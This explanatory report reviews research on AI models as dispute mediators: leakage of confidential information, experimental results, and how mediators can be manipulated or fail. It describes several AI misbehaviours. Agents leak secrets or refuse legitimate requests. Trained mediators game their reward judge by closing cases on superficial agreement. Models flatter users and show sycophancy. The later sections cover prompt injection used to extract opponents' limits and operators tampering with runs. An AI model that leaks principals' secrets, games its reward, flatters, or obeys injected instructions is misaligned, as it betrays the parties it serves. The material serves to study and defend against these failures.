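Most tests of secrecy give a model one party's secrets and have it negotiate with others. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) simulated 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents, over matters such as a power company's contract. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and judged how many of the private facts an observer could infer.

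| Model | Leaked without instructions about secrecy | Leaked despite instructions | Of these, fully revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Telling a model what to keep secret helped only a little, and most leaks were hints. For example, an official with a hidden financial interest in a project might remark that its success would help his career.

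Nobody in these negotiations was deliberately trying to extract secrets. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), a counterparty pressed 13 models to reveal them. In one example, an agent selling a used car must hide that the owner would accept $12,000. It can leak this by naming the figure or by remarking that the owner seems "pretty motivated". The nine best models leaked a secret in 12% of conversations on the main set of tasks and 18% on a newer set. Three others leaked in only 1% to 3%, but this was because they refused almost everything, including legitimate requests from the person they represented. A more careful prompt and further training each reduced one problem but made the other worse. A mediator with the same weakness would either give secrets away or say too little to be useful.

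*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models in negotiations where the counterparty sometimes used a pretext to ask for a private fact or limit. The models disclosed it in 2% to 56% of those cases. The best model represented its user faithfully in 75% of all negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based program. Among the best model's agreements, 18% involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

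Agents sometimes leak private information without being pressed for it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that did so while making a legitimate request of the other side, by adding a supporting fact nobody had asked for. Refusing to explain can also be awkward. *Trilemma* (2026) had pairs of agents divide two tasks when an agent's reason for wanting one of them was private. An agent that wanted that task had to deceive, reveal its reason or refuse to give one, and often both agents refused. A mediator has a similar problem if one firm asks whether the other is ready to go to court. It has to decline every time, because declining only when the answer is "yes" would reveal the answer.

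An AI mediator has a harder task than the models in most of these tests, because it holds secrets from both sides. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers train most language models to talk with a single user, so a model that serves several has no reliable way to track whose information is whose. It cites Mireshghallah and colleagues' earlier finding that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases when summarising meetings of several people, despite instructions to protect it. Developers have released stronger models since many of these tests, so the exact rates may be out of date, but none of the tests gives firms or governments grounds to rely on instructions alone to protect their secrets.

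A safer design would limit what the model can see instead of relying on its discretion. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats each user's information as a separate store, with strict rules about who may see what. A mediator could enforce such rules by using a separate copy of the model for each party. Each copy would turn its party's confidential information into a short report in an agreed format, a fixed program would choose the terms, and a third copy that had seen neither side's secrets would write the proposal. Secrets could then leak only through the reports and the choice of terms. But no copy would see both parties' full accounts, so the mediator might miss a trade that wasn't in either report.

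### Whether a court can demand the conversation

A court might reveal a secret that an AI system has kept from the other party. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were covered by neither attorney–client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects material that a party prepares for litigation. According to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026), FBI agents had seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched the defendant's home.

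The opinion in Midpage's *United States v. Heppner* explains that attorney–client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that both keep confidential and that serve to obtain or give legal advice. The defendant's exchanges with Claude didn't qualify, because Claude isn't a lawyer and he had used it on his own initiative. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI doesn't automatically destroy privilege, since the court only applied its usual principles. AI Law Wiki's *United States v. Heppner* contrasts the ruling with a civil case in Michigan, where a federal court protected the AI material of a litigant without a lawyer as work product because "AI tools are tools, not persons".

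Neither case involved mediation, where a contract or statute may separately protect what the parties say. It is unclear whether that protection extends to a program, so firms would be wise to state in their mediation agreement that they regard the program as their mediator, forbid the provider to keep or reuse their submissions, and agree not to use the exchanges in court. The agreement would not bind a prosecutor or an outside claimant. Erasing the provider's records would help only in part, because the parties may have copies. In the New York case, the FBI found the documents at the defendant's home.

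## How language models perform as mediators

Researchers have tested language-model mediators by asking whether people prefer their messages and whether disputants calm down, find better terms, and reach agreement. The results are encouraging for wording and tone, but much weaker for terms and agreement. None of the studies checked whether an agreement lasted.

### From written exercises to live disputes

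*Robots in the Middle* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with novice human mediators on hand-written dispute dialogues. The models did at least as well as the novices, according to *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But nobody in a hand-written dialogue can respond to the mediator, so the study could compare the quality of the mediators' messages but not their effect.

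The Habermas Machine, also from 2024, helps people with opposing views on a social or political question find common ground. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* describes how the system drafts several statements for the group and ranks them by predicting which ones each member would prefer. Hale and colleagues report that groups found common ground more often with it than with human mediators. That result doesn't carry over easily to disputes, because the group members only have to agree on a text, whereas parties to a dispute may owe each other money and may sue or attack if they dislike the outcome.

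Several later experiments use a quarrel over a purchase. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes that the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. Hale and colleagues took 1,782 such disputes, in which two people argued by text without a mediator, and had GPT-4 read each one exchange by exchange and rate from one to ten how badly it needed a mediator. The average rating was 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that settled. Ratings were also higher when the disputants later reported more frustration. These averages include the last exchanges, when a breakdown may be obvious to anyone, so they overstate how well the model could predict failure early in a dispute.

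*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an early version of this work, also tested the messages the model would write. People recruited online read recorded disputes and wrote a message at the point where they would have stepped in. Other people then compared a human's message with GPT-4's for the same dispute, without knowing which was which. In the 2026 paper, 71 of these raters preferred the model's message and 35 preferred the human's. The raters were bystanders, though, and a message that sounds helpful to them may not persuade an angry seller.

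### How a live system decides when to speak

Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator into a live version of the dispute. The buyer and the seller take turns writing in a chat, and the mediator can step in after any message. A small, fast model rates the need to intervene. If the rating is above seven, a larger model that can draw on both sides' priorities writes a message. Otherwise, the other party writes next.

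Dividing the work between two models reduces delays in the chat, because the slower one runs only when the mediator is going to write a message. The threshold of seven came from earlier trials on recorded disputes, where it led to more interventions in disputes that ended in an impasse. In the live experiment, the AI mediator intervened about seven times per dispute and the human mediators about six.

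The small model looks for problems that have already appeared, such as personal attacks or a deadlock. Hale and colleagues suggest that a mediator might do better by acting before a problem arises, but neither study tested this.

Other designs add more steps between reading the conversation and replying. In *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a "socially intelligent" mediator first checks the conversation for conflicting views of the facts, negative emotion, poor reasoning and failed communication. If a problem seems urgent enough, the mediator drafts three ways of dealing with it, scores them, and sends a message based on the best one.

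### Finding joint gains in a refund dispute

Joint gains are the value both sides get by trading concessions on issues they weigh differently. Before the dispute, Hale and Gratch's participants divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. The table below uses the buyer's points from the experiment and invented points for the seller.

| Issue | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the seller |
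|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 20 for refusing one |
| The buyer's review | 14 for keeping it | 60 for its removal |
| The seller's review | 16 for its removal | 10 for keeping it |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 10 |

A party's score is the sum of its points for the issues that go its way, and a partial refund gives each side half of its points for the refund. If the two agree on half a refund and leave both reviews in place, the buyer gets 28.5 + 14 = 42.5 points and the seller gets 10 + 10 = 20.

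A mediator who knows each side's points can do much better. If the seller pays a full refund and both sides remove their reviews, the buyer gets 57 + 16 = 73 points and the seller gets 60. The refund goes to the side that cares more about money, and the seller's reputation recovers. Adding an apology from each side would raise the scores to 86 and 70, because neither side gave any points to withholding one. Real disputants may feel differently about apologising.

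The best trade depends on how much each side values each issue. The human sellers in the experiment gave an average of 38.9 points to refusing a refund, 30.3 to removal of the buyer's review, 15.7 to keeping their own review and 15.1 to an apology. A seller with these priorities gets 30.3 points from a full refund with both reviews removed, less than the 35.2 from splitting the difference. Both sides can still gain if the seller pays a full refund and keeps its own review, while the buyer's review is removed. The buyer then gets 57 points and the seller gets 46.

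Hale and Gratch measure how much room there is for such trades by comparing the two lists of points, b for the buyer and s for the seller:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

The result is 0 if the two sides weigh the issues in the same proportions and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. It is about 0.44 for the invented seller and about 0.08 for a seller with the average points. The example is therefore more favorable to a mediator than a typical case in the experiment, where the two sides' priorities differed less.

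### What changed when an AI mediator took part

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator and buyers in earlier experiments had often stayed calm. Each seller had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator recruited online, or no mediator.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Novice human mediator |
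|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Impasse | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The differences in impasse rates aren't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show whether the AI mediator does better or worse than no mediator. The results are compatible with it lowering the impasse rate by 25 percentage points or raising it by 11. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take roughly 800 disputes in each group.

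Tone improved more clearly. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message as shares that add up to one. The combined share of anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's interventions to 0.18 just after. People may cool off after an outburst even if nobody steps in, so Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points or after messages from human mediators.

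GPT-4.1's emotion ratings are a weak point. When people rated a sample of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Fear contributed about as much as anger to the AI mediator's apparent advantage, so part of the measured calming may not be real. The comparison also covers only the messages next to each intervention, so it can't show whether the seller stayed calm.

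Anger can end talks even when a deal is close. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer accepted. They then quarrelled over the reviews and an apology, although the apology was the issue worth the fewest points to the buyer and, on average, to the sellers. The seller refused to keep negotiating "with customers like this", and the buyer walked out.

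The AI mediator also made more concrete suggestions than the human mediators. For example, it proposed that the buyer apologise while the seller removed its review and gave 20% store credit. Human mediators typically told both sides that they would have to compromise. Most of the AI's messages did several things at once, such as asking for information and proposing a trade, while most human messages did only one. Hale and Gratch therefore place the AI closer to evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions, even though it was instructed to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible.

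These suggestions may have led to better deals. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, their combined scores tended to be higher with the AI mediator than with a human one. The result was marginal (p = 0.056). Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 5.6% of the time. The pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' scores but not for the AI buyer's. Because a walkout scored zero for both sides, a higher average could also come from more agreements rather than better terms.

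The experimenters showed both the AI mediator and the untrained human mediators the points that each side had given to the issues, and the AI made better use of this information. A mediator in a real dispute would first have to find out what the parties want, which may be harder than combining their wishes into a proposal.

The results are also limited because GPT-4o played the buyer. More than half of the disputes without a mediator ended in an impasse, compared with about one in five in earlier experiments where people played both sides. A mediator that calms a person arguing with GPT-4o may have less to do, or may face different problems, when both sides are people.

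### Disputes between two people

Hale and colleagues also ran 98 live disputes over the jersey, each with two human disputants and a novice human mediator. The mediators intervened in about 83% of the disputes. When they intervened, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, compared with 77% when they stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own contribution more highly than the disputants did.

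Only humans mediated these disputes. Afterwards, the researchers removed the mediators' messages and had GPT-4o mark where it would have intervened. Of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% of the others. Mediators who intervened for the same kinds of reason as the model, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand, also had significantly fewer impasses.

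This doesn't show that GPT-4o would have prevented the other impasses. A dispute so calm that neither the human nor the model would have stepped in counted as a perfect match in timing, and it would probably have ended in agreement anyway. The measure also adds up mismatches over the whole conversation, so long and difficult disputes tend to look like poor matches. Both features favor finding a link between timing and impasse, yet the link fell short of conventional significance (p = 0.08). The link between reasons and impasse was stronger (p = 0.013), but it may still reflect differences between disputes rather than between mediators. Hale and colleagues say that only an experiment with a language model mediating between two human disputants could settle the question.

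*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment, though its participants had no existing grievance. Groups of three discussed a policy question, chose a charity together, and negotiated over a pool of real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power. A language model facilitated and could step in at any time. In 144 groups it followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task. The researchers then used language models to draw up 53 general rules from those conversations and the participants' feedback, and tested the new rules with 154 other groups.

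With the new rules, the facilitator took about 25% fewer turns and wrote 29% fewer words, yet participants felt more comfortable speaking, reported less friction, and rated their group as no less productive. An AI mediator may therefore do as well when it speaks less, and what it says may matter more than how often it speaks. But every group had an AI facilitator, so the study can't show whether people negotiate better with one than without. The two sets of groups also took part in separate rounds, and other differences between the rounds may have affected the results.

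### A comparison with professional mediators

The novices in these experiments had no training, so outperforming them is a low standard. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* compared an AI system with professional mediators, but only in preparing one person for a dispute with two imaginary roommates.

The system has four modules, all using GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate. Another conducts the conversation, a third approves or rejects each reply before the person sees it, and the last writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session. The system has no information about the other roommates' wishes, so it can help a person work out what to trade but can't find a deal.

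The language model's estimates of people's preferences were more accurate than the professionals', with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This suggests that a language model could ask people for some of the information that Hale and Gratch supplied in advance. However, the participants had no reason to hide their preferences from someone who was helping them prepare.

People's confidence that the negotiation would end well for everyone rose by similar amounts with the AI system (from 3.27 to 4.07 on a five-point scale) and with the professionals (from 3.18 to 3.91). Only the professionals significantly raised people's confidence in their own ability to negotiate. Neither made people feel significantly better prepared to understand the other side, which is a major aim of mediation.

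In the second study, 22 new participants used a version instructed to affirm less and challenge more. The checking module rejected or questioned 22.2% of draft replies, compared with 2.6% before. The earlier version had let most affirming replies through because each looked harmless by itself. Confidence in negotiating now rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in trust was no longer significant. The paper suggests that people used to agreeable chatbots may find a more challenging one jarring at first. The first study's gain in trust may therefore have come partly from flattery.

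No negotiation followed in either study, so neither can show whether the preparation led to more or better agreements. The practical case for such a system rests more on the fact that many parties may otherwise not prepare at all. In a survey by Wissler and Hinshaw that the paper cites, 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases had no substantive talks with the parties before the first session.

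### Simulated disputes

Simulations let researchers run thousands of disputes and change one thing at a time. They can suggest how a mediator might fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would respond, because language models play the parties.

*PROMEDIATE* uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. In one, a drug company and a health insurer bargain over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties, and GPT-4.1 scores how far they agree on each topic based on what they write. The table gives the average rise in that score, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten.

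| The parties' style | No mediator | Simple AI mediator | "Socially intelligent" AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so the smallest differences may be noise. The more elaborate mediator helped most, in relative terms, when the parties competed. Both mediators did worse than no mediator when the parties avoided their most contentious topics and settled easier ones first. A mediator that keeps returning to the hard topics may disrupt an approach that was already working. A mediator made almost no difference when the parties had no set style.

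Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each intervention addressed the problem in the conversation. These ratings did not correlate with whether agreement grew faster afterwards (the correlation was 0.01). They suggest that stubborn parties reject even good proposals, and that a good mediator sometimes has to reveal a hidden disagreement, which temporarily lowers agreement. Whatever the reason, the result is a reason to be wary of judging mediators by their messages, as *Robots in the Middle* and the comparison that GPT-4 won by 71 votes to 35 both did.

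*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 972 real Chinese cases from published books on mediation and used a language model to turn them into dialogues. Most of the cases concern neighbours, work, family or land, and only 1.6% concern the management of companies. It then tested AI mediators on these cases with simulated parties. General-purpose models settled between 68% and 86% of disputes, and two models specialised in law settled 54% to 66%. Most of the models were small or several years old, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current models mediate.

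Wei and colleagues also trained their own mediator, partly by rewarding it when another model judged that the dispute was close to a settlement. This reward raised its success rate from 77% to 91% but made little difference to the parties' attitudes. On a four-step scale from resistance to acceptance, attitudes improved by an average of 0.99 steps with the reward and 0.97 without it.

Wei and colleagues found that mediators sometimes took what they call a short-cut resolution, closing a case on superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. They attribute this to models exploiting weaknesses in the judge that assigns their reward. Kydd argued that a mediator who wants a settlement too much might give false warnings, but such a mediator can also pursue a settlement by leaving a difficult claim out of the discussion.

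Superficial agreement can also come from the parties. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. When the parties had no special instructions, they all accepted the mediator's solution in 82% of the disputes. This fell to 29% when one party competed and to 11% when all of them did. The parties' behaviour made far more difference here than the choice of mediator did in *PROMEDIATE*.

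When all the simulated parties were told to be accommodating and put others' interests first, 97% of the disputes settled and consensus was high, at 75.5 out of 100, but the parties' satisfaction was only 53.4. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while remaining dissatisfied. The result comes from the researchers' instructions and not from anything the mediator did. The evidence is also modest, because satisfaction was well below consensus even without those instructions (54.8 compared with 71.0). The pattern is still plausible for people. For example, a small supplier that depends on a large customer may accept almost any terms a mediator proposes, and its resentment would not show in the settlement rate.

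When Chen and colleagues rewrote the cases to emphasise misconduct such as deception, only 36% settled, compared with 68% when they emphasised an outside cause such as a natural disaster. Even the best AI mediator named only about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for a case, or 36% with a tool for searching legal texts. An evaluative mediator, which tells two companies how a court would decide, would need to do far better, though newer models may do so.

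### Honesty and lasting agreement

The experiments differ so much in who took part that a good result in one can't fill a gap in another.

| Study | Disputants | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | A person and an AI buyer | Novices, no mediator | Tone, joint gains, agreement |
| Hale and colleagues, recorded disputes | Two people, not live | Novices | Preferred messages |
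| Hale and colleagues, live disputes | Two people | Novices who acted more or less like a model | Agreement, satisfaction |
| *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* | One person, preparing | Professionals | Trust, confidence, estimated preferences |
| Liu and colleagues, live groups | Three people, no prior dispute | Another AI facilitator | Comfort, friction |
| Liu and colleagues, simulations | Language models | Other AI mediators, no mediator | Growth in consensus |
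| Wei and colleagues | Language models | Other AI mediators | Settlement, attitudes |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models | Different behaviour and causes | Settlement, satisfaction |

Only the study of preparation included professional mediators. No experiment had an AI mediate between two people in dispute with each other.

None of them tested what happens when a party gains by lying to the mediator, either. Hale and Gratch paid disputants according to the priorities they had entered, so a seller had no true priorities that differed from the ones entered. In a real dispute a seller could have such priorities and hide them, and the refund example shows why that matters.

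Suppose a mediator proposes the terms with the highest combined score. If the invented seller reports its points honestly, the mediator proposes a full refund, removal of both reviews and an apology from each side, which gives the buyer 86 points and the seller 70. If the seller instead swaps its two largest numbers, claiming 60 points for refusing a refund and 20 for removal of the buyer's review, refusing the refund appears to be worth more to the seller than the 57 points a refund is worth to the buyer. The mediator then proposes no refund and leaves the other terms unchanged. The seller's true score rises to 90, the buyer's falls to 29, and the total falls from 156 to 119. The buyer might still accept, because walking away was worth nothing in the experiment.

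A language model might detect that the seller's messages don't match the priorities the seller reported, for example if the seller keeps returning to the review. Nobody has measured how often models detect such mismatches. In the laboratory test with a fixed-rule computer mediator, parties could gain from a false report, and many weak parties didn't admit their weakness to the mediator even though it kept that information secret.

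The experiments also end when the talks do, so they don't measure whether agreements last. The closest measure is Chen and colleagues' estimate of litigation risk, in which a language model uses the full mediation transcript to estimate how likely the dispute is to end up in court. The estimate was lowest when all the parties accommodated each other, the same condition in which they seemed to agree without being satisfied. A model that has only the transcript may mistake a party that has given in for one that is content. To find out whether AI-mediated settlements hold, researchers would have to check months later whether the parties had paid, complied or gone to court.

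## How an AI mediator can be manipulated or fail

A firm with $10 million at stake has good reason to try to trick an AI mediator, and a government in a border dispute has more. The company that runs the mediator could also interfere with it, and a language model can fail even when nobody manipulates it. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which language models compare two answers, shop or bargain for someone. This evidence can show which failures to expect, but not how often they would happen in mediation.

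### What a party can do

A party can submit false evidence and hope that the model accepts it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine language models made a total of 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents. On about half of the trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the others'. The models bought the fake on 37% of those trips. Claude Opus never bought it, and the other eight models did so on 16% to 60% of those trips.

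In 137 of the 315 cases where a model wrote that the fake looked suspicious, it bought the fake anyway. The models could have asked the shopper a question first, but none asked about the deal. A mediator might likewise remark that a supplier's test report looks odd and still base its proposal on the report. A designer can prevent this with a rule that any recorded doubt about a document stops the process until a person has looked at the document. The rule doesn't help with forgeries that the model believes, or with genuine documents that a party has picked to give a false impression.

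A party can also hide an awkward fact among thousands of irrelevant pages. A model can read them all, but reading costs money, so an operator may limit how much it reads. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports on a working paper, not yet peer-reviewed, by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. They had eight models choose between coffee products and request each piece of information separately. When requests were free and the goal was vague, the models picked the lowest price per unit of weight 89% of the time. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, they did so 29% of the time, and they often didn't request the weight.

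When the goal specified the lowest price per weight, the models still chose correctly 83% of the time despite the cost. So each party could give the mediator specific questions that it must answer from the files. This works only if someone already suspects what the other side has hidden there.

#### Order and length

Researchers have measured the effects of order and length mostly by asking language models which of several answers to a question is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the advantage of appearing in a favoured position at up to 10–15 percentage points. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a smaller effect in 15,000 rankings of five answers each. Without bias, the answer in each position would be ranked first 20% of the time, and the actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Order can matter more in other tasks. In the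 Christmas shopping test, the models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it wasn't.

The usual defence is to run the mediator twice, reversing the order in which it reads the two sides' accounts. Suppose it values a buyer's loss from a late delivery at $540,000 when it reads the buyer's account first, and at $460,000 when it reads the seller's first. Averaging the two to $500,000 cancels the effect of order, and both sides can use the $80,000 gap to judge how uncertain the estimate is. Swapping the two companies' names as well, as in the test for national bias, shows whether the model favours one of them.

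Swapping the order of the answers is less useful when the model has to pick a winner. The common rule is to accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise to call a tie. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on examples written to mislead them. One possible reason is that a tie counts as a mistake when one answer is better. Swapping also cannot detect a preference for a writing style, because the style moves with the text.

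Studies conflict on whether AI models favour longer answers when judging. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 models tested had a length bias of about 0.01 or less, roughly a tenth of what studies found in 2023, though the paper warns against generalising from its single test. *Judging the Judges* had models compare answers with expanded versions of the same answers, with a score of zero meaning no preference. Two Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer version, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12.

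The difference may depend partly on how a writer adds length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that they penalised obvious filler, but several rewarded elaboration that looked like substance. A party would therefore gain little by repeating itself, but might gain by adding plausible detail to a weak claim. A page limit for both sides reduces this advantage, but it also hurts a party whose case really is complicated.

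#### Rehearsing on a copy

These averages come from texts that nobody had tuned to exploit a particular model. A party with a copy of the mediator could test many versions of the same claim and submit the one that works best. Suppose that rewording a $1 million claim, without changing any facts, shifts the mediator's assessment by an amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of $50,000. The best of ten versions would then gain the party about $77,000 on average, and the best of 100 about $125,000.

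Parties may have a copy of the mediator's weights so that nobody can secretly retrain it, but a party with a copy can also rehearse on it. If both sides rehearse equally, their gains partly cancel out, so the advantage goes to the side that can run more trials.

A party may not need a copy of the mediator. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to imitate an opponent from the record of earlier negotiations. Before each move, the agent proposed several strategies, simulated how the talks would continue under each, and chose the one with the best simulated result. It did significantly better over repeated rounds than agents without this method. Although the opponent in this study was another negotiator, an insurer that brings hundreds of claims to the same mediator could build a similar imitation of the mediator,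 while a customer with a single claim could not.

Using several models makes rehearsal less profitable. If five models respond to wording independently and the mediator averages their assessments, the best of 100 versions gains the party about $56,000 instead of $125,000, and each version costs five times as much to test. The parties could also pick one of the five models at random after both have filed their submissions. Neither method protects against a version that sways all five models.

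#### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a party places text in a submission to make a language model follow that party's instructions instead of the ones it was given. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes how well this worked in a competition between AI negotiators. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer.

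The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever they proposed anything worse than that, it pressed them with a standard question from a popular negotiation method. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations. The agent didn't win the competition because the ranking also counted opponents' satisfaction, on which it scored in the bottom 4%. The overall winner's instructions included safeguards to keep opponents from reading its analysis.

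*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* compared injection with other tactics on 17 openly available models. The figures below are changes in percentage points from talks with a cooperative counterpart.

| Counterpart's tactic | Breaches of the user's interests or instructions | Negotiations in which the agent served its user faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | +16 | −12 |
| Refusing to move | +3 | −9 |
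| Very low offers | +6 | −7 |
| Fishing for private information | +4 | −3 |
| False urgency | +1 | 0 |
| Claims of authority | 0 | +1 |

Strong models were affected too. The rate of faithful service fell from 82% to 63% for the best model and from 71% to 38% for another. Plain stubbornness harmed results almost as much as injection did but caused far fewer breaches.

Injection could be harder to notice in mediation than in these tests. In court, the opponent's lawyers read every exhibit and might spot a planted instruction, but in a caucus only the mediator reads what a party submits, so the other side sees only a worse proposal. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could read the submissions first, or a separate program could reduce them to a fixed list of facts and figures. If each party has its own copy of the model, as in the design for protecting secrets, a successful injection reaches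 only the copy that reads that party's files. It can still corrupt that copy's report, much as a party can misreport its strength to a fixed-rule mediator.

### What the operator can do

The company that runs an AI mediator controls its instructions, model and records. If the company's largest customer were an insurer, it could add an instruction to favour low settlements, and the claimants would have no way to tell. Such instructions are normally private. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* notes that companies don't publish what they tell their shopping agents, and that the instructions differ between agents.

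Replacing the model can change the result even when the instructions stay the same. In the article's test, three Claude models each received the same list of 20 coffees and the same request 50 times. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times. Judging what settlement is fair is also partly a matter of taste. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees, and researchers then reran the trades with other models and other instructions. Changing the model affected how well the agents did more than changing the instructions did. Parties who check only a mediator's prompt may therefore miss a change of model, which can affect the outcome more.

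To detect an unannounced update to the model, the parties can write a set of invented disputes, record how the agreed version handles them, and run them again before each session. They need to run each dispute several times, because a language model's answers vary even when the model has not changed. The test fails if the operator recognises the invented disputes and sends them to the agreed version instead of the updated one.

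The operator can also exploit that variation by running the mediator several times and keeping only the record it prefers. Suppose a mediator's proposals favour the buyer in half of all runs. An operator that secretly runs it three times and presents only the best result for the buyer can show a favourable proposal 87.5% of the time, and the log of the presented run would look normal.

A log protects the parties only if it covers every run and the operator can't edit it later. Microsoft and BNY, a large custody bank, have tried detailed logging in a pilot where AI agents negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill within preset limits. According to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*, the pilot's protocol records the agents' messages, the control checks and the human decisions.

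Checking the log is harder in mediation because neither party may read the other's confidential messages. The program could send both parties a digital fingerprint of the whole log after every entry, which would expose later changes, and an auditor whom both sides trust could read the full log. These measures deter tampering, but the logs record only what the model wrote, not why. They also omit runs on machines outside the logging system, so the parties need proof of which machine and program produced the proposal.

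### What can go wrong without any interference

Language models sometimes state invented facts as fluently as real ones. In mediation, such an error can go uncorrected for a long time when each side talks to the mediator privately. Suppose a seller asks in its caucus whether $400,000 would be enough to settle, and the model tells the buyer that the seller has offered $400,000. The buyer then feels cheated when the seller denies making an offer.

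A designer can have a simple program store each offer once a party has confirmed it, and allow the model to quote offers only from that store. Ordinary code can also check that any words the model quotes from a document appear on the page it cites. Neither safeguard helps when the model misunderstands a genuine clause.

#### Agreeing with whoever spoke last

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The AI system that affirmed people too readily before a dispute with roommates had only one user, but a mediator has two who want to hear opposite things. A sycophantic mediator may side with whoever wrote last.

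An invented example shows how this could affect a settlement. The buyer claims 100 and the seller says it owes nothing. After every message, the mediator's estimate of the right amount moves a fifth of the way towards the sender's position. If the two take turns, the estimate eventually alternates between about 56 after the buyer's messages and 44 after the seller's, so having the last word moves the estimate by about 11 points. If the buyer instead sends two messages for each one from the seller, the estimate after the seller's messages is about 59, which is 15 points higher than when they take turns.

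The mediator can avoid favoring whichever side has the last word by giving both sides a deadline, reading the two final submissions together, and starting its assessment afresh. It can then repeat the assessment with the submissions in reverse order to check whether the one it reads last still has an advantage. Starting afresh doesn't stop the model from flattering each party in its private caucus, which could leave both too confident to settle.

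#### Uneven languages

Language models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which models that grade texts gave lower scores to texts in languages with little training data. It also cites evidence that models favor familiar-looking text, whether or not it is more accurate. If a German manufacturer and a Cambodian supplier each write in their own language, the supplier may start at a disadvantage.

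Translating everything into one language puts both sides' texts in the same form, but the supplier bears the risk of translation errors. The parties could instead have professionals translate both files into both languages, then compare the mediator's assessments in each language. A difference between them would reveal the problem, but not which assessment was right.

#### Acting without authority

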